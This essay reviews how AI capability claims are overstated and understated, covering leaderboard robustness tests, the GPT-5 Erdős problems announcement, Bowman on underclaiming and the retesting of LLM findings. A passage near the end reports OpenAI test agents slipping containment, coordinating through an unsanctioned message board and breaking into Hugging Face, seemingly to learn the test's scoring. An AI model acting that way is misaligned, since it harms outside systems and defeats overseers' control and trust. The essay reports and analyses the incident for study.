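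Oh applies three tests to a pair of systems to examine the individual results behind their averages. Suppose system A has error rates of 10, 21, 21, 21 and 21 on five datasets, and system B has an error rate of 20 on each. A has the better average, 18.8 against 20.

| Test | What it measures | Fails at | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | The average difference between the systems, divided by the standard deviation of the differences | 0.2 or less | 0.24 |
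| Win rate | The share of datasets on which the system with the better average wins | 0.6 or less | 0.2 |
| Breakdown point | The smallest share of datasets whose removal would tie or reverse the ranking | 0.2 or less | 0.2 |

The differences in A's favour are 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. They average 1.2 and have a standard deviation of about 4.9, so A narrowly passes on effect size. It fails on win rate because it wins on only one dataset in five, and on breakdown point because, without that dataset, A would average 21 and B would lead.

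A's better average is still useful to someone with equal amounts of all five kinds of data, since A will make fewer errors overall. But a reader who hears that A is the state of the art and picks it for just one of the five kinds has a four in five chance of picking the worse system.

### Results on ten leaderboards

Oh took up to 20 of the top systems from each of ten leaderboards and compared every pair. The ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, because Oh split one by type of task and scored another in two ways. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each test and the percentage that failed at least one.

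| Leaderboard | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| VBench (video generation) | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena (predicting numbers from tables) | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
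| TabArena (sorting into several classes) | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena (sorting into two classes) | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, absolute error) | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, squared error) | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Oh summarises this as a failure in more than half of comparisons between top models. The failure rate is about 52% across all 1,702 pairs, but it is below half on four of the ten leaderboards. The time series results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Both rows use the same models and datasets, but squaring the errors lets one unusual dataset dominate the average.

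Oh counts a pair as fragile if it fails any one test, which looks like a way to get a high number. Oh defends this by saying that the count measures how often at least one common expectation is unmet, and is not a standard for publication. The choice makes little difference in practice because the same pairs tend to fail several tests. On nine of the ten leaderboards, the combined figure is less than eight points above the figure for the most-failed test. On eight of them that test is the breakdown point, so the result depends mostly on whether the breakdown test is fair.

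The breakdown test is strict in that it removes the datasets on which the winner did best, so any close ranking will look fragile. But on the speech leaderboard, which has only eight datasets, a pair fails only if removing a single dataset undoes the ranking, and nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

The row for predicting numbers from tables is less convincing because Oh did not use TabArena's ranking. TabArena rates systems by their wins against each other, whereas Oh averaged their raw errors, and datasets with large numbers, such as prices, can dominate that average. The effect sizes suggest that this happened. If one dataset out of 13 accounts for the whole difference between two systems, the effect size is about 0.28, which matches the average Oh found. Some of the fragility in that row therefore probably comes from Oh's averaging rather than from the leaderboard.

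Oh's three tests can also be too lenient. With eight datasets, a system can pass them all by luck. On the speech leaderboard, 54% of pairs passed all three, but an ordinary significance test found a difference in only 9%.

Oh checked whether the results depend on the thresholds, but the paper overstates how well they hold up. The main text says that the failure rate stays "above 50%" on all ten leaderboards even under the most lenient single threshold, but four leaderboards are below 50% at the normal thresholds. When Oh lowered the win-rate threshold to 0.5, so that winning on a bare majority of datasets was enough, the rates ranged from 35% to 75%, with five leaderboards below 50%. The appendix gives this range correctly. The broader conclusion still holds, since a third of pairs is still a lot.

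Most of the pairs do not include the top-ranked system, which is the one that authors call the state of the art. In Oh's figures for the MMLU ranking, at least one test failed in 53% of pairs among the top ten models, but in only 20% among the top 60. This is unsurprising because models near the top have similar scores, but it means that the evidence is weakest where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art.

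### Whether averages are enough

Oh accepts that averages help people find good models but denies that they justify a claim of general superiority. Someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may get a model that is weak at chemistry. Oh's argument is persuasive because an engineer who only wants to know which model is best on average loses nothing if a paper claims "lowest average error" instead of "state of the art". But it assumes that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best average, which Oh did not test.

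Adding more tasks does not necessarily solve the problem. When Oh drew subsets of the MMLU subjects, the failure rate was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. Tasks in one benchmark often share sources and formats, so a new task may add little independent evidence. Oh also grants some merit to the complaint that experienced researchers already know all this, but replies that knowing it has not changed how they write.

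Tests in late 2026 showed that models with the highest overall rankings can still fall short on office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

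Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders of an earlier round in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. The score is the share of a task's requirements that a model's work met, and at 100% Epoch would be content to automate the task. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% need not mean 65% of the way to automation, because models may meet the easier requirements first. But they had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The average therefore excludes work that Epoch has already partly handed over, so reading it as a measure of all Epoch's work would be underclaiming.

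Equal averages don't make the two leaders interchangeable either. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, so it could easily have missed a difference between them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch's overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on another benchmark, which had 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but they found it similarly weak at software engineering. Buyers who need a model for programming should therefore choose differently from those who need one for mathematics, and a claim that one model is "the best" doesn't help either group decide.

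### Remedies

The easiest remedy is more exact wording. Oh recommends "achieves lowest average error" or "ranks first on this benchmark" when a lead is narrow or uneven. Since readers may take even "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority, authors should add the win rate and effect size, which they can calculate from scores they already have. It would have been accurate to write that Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 on MMLU with CoT@32 and trailed it with 5-shot prompting.

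Individual authors have little reason to be the first to tone down their claims, because cautious papers compete with bold ones and reviewers often ask for a comparison with the latest state of the art. Oh therefore wants conferences to act together. Reviewers would be instructed in the guidelines to check whether a paper's wording matches its reported numbers, and authors would state on submission checklists how robust a ranking is. Reviewers would also stop routinely demanding more baselines. Leaderboards could print confidence intervals or win rates beside the averages. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, already prints confidence intervals.

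These rules are modeled on medicine, where the CONSORT checklist requires researchers to disclose how they ran a clinical trial, and the GRADE framework rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Oh credits both with improving reporting, but offers no evidence that a checklist would restrain claims in machine learning. NeurIPS already has a checklist, and as James and colleagues point out, reviewers must still check by hand whether the evidence supports each claim.

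RIGOURATE, the tool that James and colleagues released in January 2026, is meant to automate part of that work. They built it from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, choosing only papers whose reviewers all agreed on the overall score. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, then searched the rest of each paper for relevant text, tables and figures. The models scored each claim for overstatement using the paper alone, and again with each peer review added. Adding a review raised the scores by an average of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

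James and colleagues then trained smaller models to reproduce these scores. Training raised the best model's concordance with the eight models' average from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 means identical scores. Its scores were off by about 0.15 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a bold claim from a cautious one, but not to distinguish two claims of similar strength.

The evidence that the scores match human judgement is thin. The automatic scores used to train the model had an agreement of 0.62 with two human raters, based on only 30 claims each. James and colleagues did not report how well the trained model itself agrees with people, and its errors add to any disagreement between people and the training scores. They say that a high score should prompt a human reviewer to look more closely and should not be grounds for rejection.

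RIGOURATE also compares a claim only with the evidence in the same paper. It might detect that a table contradicts an abstract, but not that a rival's score is a year old, as GPT-4's was when Anthropic announced Claude 3, or that the authors tuned their own system more carefully than the baseline.

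## GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems, and the danger of claiming too little

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor curiosities to questions central to number theory. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists each as open or solved. In October 2025 a vice president of OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. The announcement was false, but it grew out of an accurate one over three posts on the social network X.

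Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across Erdős problem 339 one evening and thought it looked too easy to still be open, according to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026). Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted the news on 12 October. In the post, quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Bubeck called the model "superhuman at literature search", put the word "solved" in quotation marks, and explained that GPT-5 had found that someone solved the problem 20 years earlier. One rediscovered paper is weak evidence for "superhuman", but the post was clear that GPT-5 had not produced a new proof.

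Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had taken leave to work at OpenAI. Using ChatGPT, they found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. Sellke's post described ten problems "listed as open". Bloom's website did list them that way, but readers can no longer tell from that phrase that the solutions were already in print, and anyone who doesn't know how Bloom keeps the list will assume that "open" means unsolved.

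Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them "open for decades". That change turned a fact about a website into a claim about mathematics. "Found" can mean looked up or worked out, but if nobody had solved the problems before, GPT-5 must have worked the solutions out. The Decoder points out that Bubeck, who knew what the model had contributed, also used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

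Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil's post then disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing".

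Overclaims are usually exaggerations, but this one was wrong. Correcting it didn't change any of the numbers, since ten problems did move from open to solved on the site, and "listed as open" would have described them accurately. Bloom also thought the search was "already useful and impressive enough" without embellishment. Papers that solve an Erdős problem may use different terms or never mention Erdős, so even the person who maintains the list can miss them.

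### What the retraction did not show

Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of this was again literature search. Google's Gemini, for example, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089. In many other cases, models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original and valid proof of a previously unproved result with little human input.

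Sawhney and Sellke had been looking for existing papers, starting from a problem that looked too easy to be open. Nobody had tested whether GPT-5 could prove the ten results itself, so Weil's retraction was not evidence about whether language models could do original mathematics. Anyone who concluded from the embarrassment that such models only look things up would have been proved wrong within four months.

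Howlett's article also describes AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", a forecast that was soon out of date. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a geometry conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. In September, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the company published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Howlett had good reasons for caution in February. That month, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished work, in a challenge called First Proof, and one observer, Daniel Litt, found most of the circulating "proofs" bogus. But this evidence concerned the models of early 2026, and one round of bad proofs could not show how far AI was from solving major open problems.

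### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had warned about this kind of mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Bowman argued that researchers had reacted to hype by describing systems as less capable than they were. He accepted that hype was real and probably worst in company publicity and the media, and called the 2018 claim of human parity in translation severely overstated.

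Some underclaiming comes from citing the failures of old models as if they were current. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding distracting sentences to passages fooled reading-comprehension systems but not people. The best system in their study fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. Authors kept citing the result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", although a 2019 system scored 69 on the same altered passages, down from 89 on the originals. The 2017 result was still a fair warning that such systems are brittle, but its scores were badly out of date.

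To see how common the delay was, Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The sample was small, and a similar count at another conference later that year gave a somewhat shorter typical delay of two years.

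Bowman grants that careful analysis takes time and that researchers may need an older model to reproduce an earlier effect. But the choice of model matters. On one set of commonsense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that works with nearly the same code, got 96% right. A reader of the literature on a topic will find the successes of new systems next to the weaknesses of old ones, and may conclude that the successes are fake.

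Other authors treated an argument about meaning as a claim about behaviour. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and a world outside it. But by that definition, a translation program could build a rich model of the world from text, use it to translate every sentence superbly, and still not have learned meaning. The argument therefore implies nothing about how well the program translates. Some later papers cited it as though Bender and Koller had run experiments and found models using shortcuts. One paper used it to motivate a new training method that still relied on text alone, which could not help if the argument is right.

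Bowman also objects to how people interpret adversarial test sets, which, like the Last Translation Benchmark, consist of items chosen because models failed on them. Low scores on such a set don't measure ability. Even a careful person could score zero on a set chosen this way, because annotators often disagree on questions that call for judgement, and someone could build a test entirely from the items on which that person differed from the majority. Such sets help researchers find weaknesses, but authors had cited scores on them to support sweeping claims, such as that language models ignore negation.

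### Why underclaiming could do harm

Bowman's argument about present harms is aimed at people who criticise AI for good reasons. Suppose a company screens job applications with a biased model, and researchers tell it that the model doesn't understand language. If the company sees every day that the model sorts applications the way it wants, it will probably stop trusting the researchers, and then ignore them when they correctly say that the model discriminates. The discrimination harms the applicants, so nothing in the company's own experience would change its mind. Bowman cites no study of companies that reacted this way, but the argument is plausible and gives critics a practical reason to be exact about what a system can do.

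Bowman's other argument is that governments and researchers can't prepare for the effects of language systems if they misjudge how far the technology has come. Bowman expected these systems to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make surveillance and disinformation more effective. Bowman also discusses the fear that highly capable AI could escape human control, perhaps catastrophically. If the fear is justified, NLP researchers should shift their effort towards safety. If it rests on a misunderstanding, these researchers are well placed to correct it, but only if outsiders trust their account of what current systems can do.

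Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes, and defends the asymmetry by arguing that developers are likely to deliberately reproduce a model's successes in the next generation, but not its failures. Bowman also suspects that overclaiming contributes to underclaiming. When impressive benchmark scores keep leading to disappointment, it is rational to distrust the next impressive score, so better benchmarks would reduce both errors.

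### Retesting fifty findings

Bowman had wanted researchers to repeat old analyses on newer models. Five years later, Queen and Zou (2026) at Stanford did so in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They took 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line showing how the strength of the effect changed with model release date, on a scale where 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means gone. They classed a finding as expired if its trend line had fallen to 0.2 or below by 30 September 2026.

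| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of long texts; dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software package names; falling for jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety rules |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring a model's own output when judging; praise that follows the user's preference |

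In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models rarely invented a reference. Most findings in the whole set had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

The original papers were not necessarily wrong. A statement about ChatGPT in 2023 can still be true of ChatGPT as it was then, but repeating it in 2026 as a statement about "AI" is underclaiming. Queen and Zou classify an effect as "expired" based on the trend, so it may remain strong in some individual models.

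The underlying weaknesses may also fade more slowly than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Findings become famous because they are striking, and a striking first result often shrinks on any retest. Developers also know the famous failures and may have trained models to handle those prompts, so a model that correctly counts the letters in "strawberry" might still fail on a less famous task of the same kind. Since 11 of the 50 findings held up or grew stronger, dismissing a reported weakness only because it is old will sometimes be overclaiming.

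Long delays are still common. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examines how old the models were in 40 records, most of them studies. A preprint on finance exams from December 2025 tested a model about 21 days old. A journal article on teaching assistants for engineering students, published two months later, used GPT-4o, then about 634 days old.

Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which stated that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on written biology questions. The paper's methods section identifies the AI as GPT-4o, and its discussion section acknowledges the limitation. Turner concludes that researchers should post their work before peer review. That would have helped only a little here, because GPT-4o was already about 19 months old when the journal received the paper in December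 2025. Naming the model in the sentence that makes the claim would have helped more.

Testing old models also weakens research on harms, much as Bowman feared. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study of models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, which found that using chatbots for therapy may breach ethical standards. The same problem may well exist in newer systems, but a company that sells one can reply that the study didn't test it.

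### The argument that the summer of 2026 was hype

In September 2026 Emily Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that AI companies had spent months advertising hacking skills and mathematical breakthroughs that looked much less impressive once experts examined them. Some of the column's claims have held up better than others.

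Gebru and Bender's targets include Anthropic's claim in April that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities, and here they had a point. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which was the skill Anthropic had advertised.

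The hacking ability in general was more than marketing. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute is a government body with nothing to sell, and no model had beaten its small, weakly defended test network until April.

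Gebru and Bender next discuss how OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. They attribute the break-in to poor security at OpenAI and reject talk of "rogue" models, which they say shifts blame from the company to its product. A University of Sydney commentary likewise calls the incident "a gross failure of security governance". Some popular accounts were overblown. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) attacks one that described the agents as "secret AI civilizations". He also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects to that language but accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

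Seth's position fits the evidence better than negligence alone does. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI is responsible for the poor containment that let the agents get out, but that doesn't explain why so many of them used the opening together. People who treat the incident as ordinary carelessness may fix the leak and never study the behaviour.

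The claim about mathematics has held up least well. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the column, reports that mathematicians had decided the results from OpenAI's Astra model were less new than they first appeared. It adds that some accused the company of plagiarism, and that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had suggested it borrowed others' work improperly. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method behind the Navier–Stokes solution after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

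A computer check can establish that a proof is correct but not who had the idea, so the dispute over credit is still open. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI overclaimed its model's originality. But OpenAI's proof is correct, and AI agents wrote it. Buckmaster's later work also makes it hard to argue that AI contributed little. OpenAI had shown that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* how Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the same result that month without an outside force, relying heavily on AI. Gebru and Bender could not have known about this later proof in September.

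They also observe that mathematics and programming suit AI developers because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models in those fields. This is a good reason not to infer general "superintelligence" from a proof. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work support this caution, since the models at the top of its index still fell short of the standard it sets for employees. But outsiders can use the same kind of checking to verify the proofs without trusting the company, so the observation gives little reason to doubt them.
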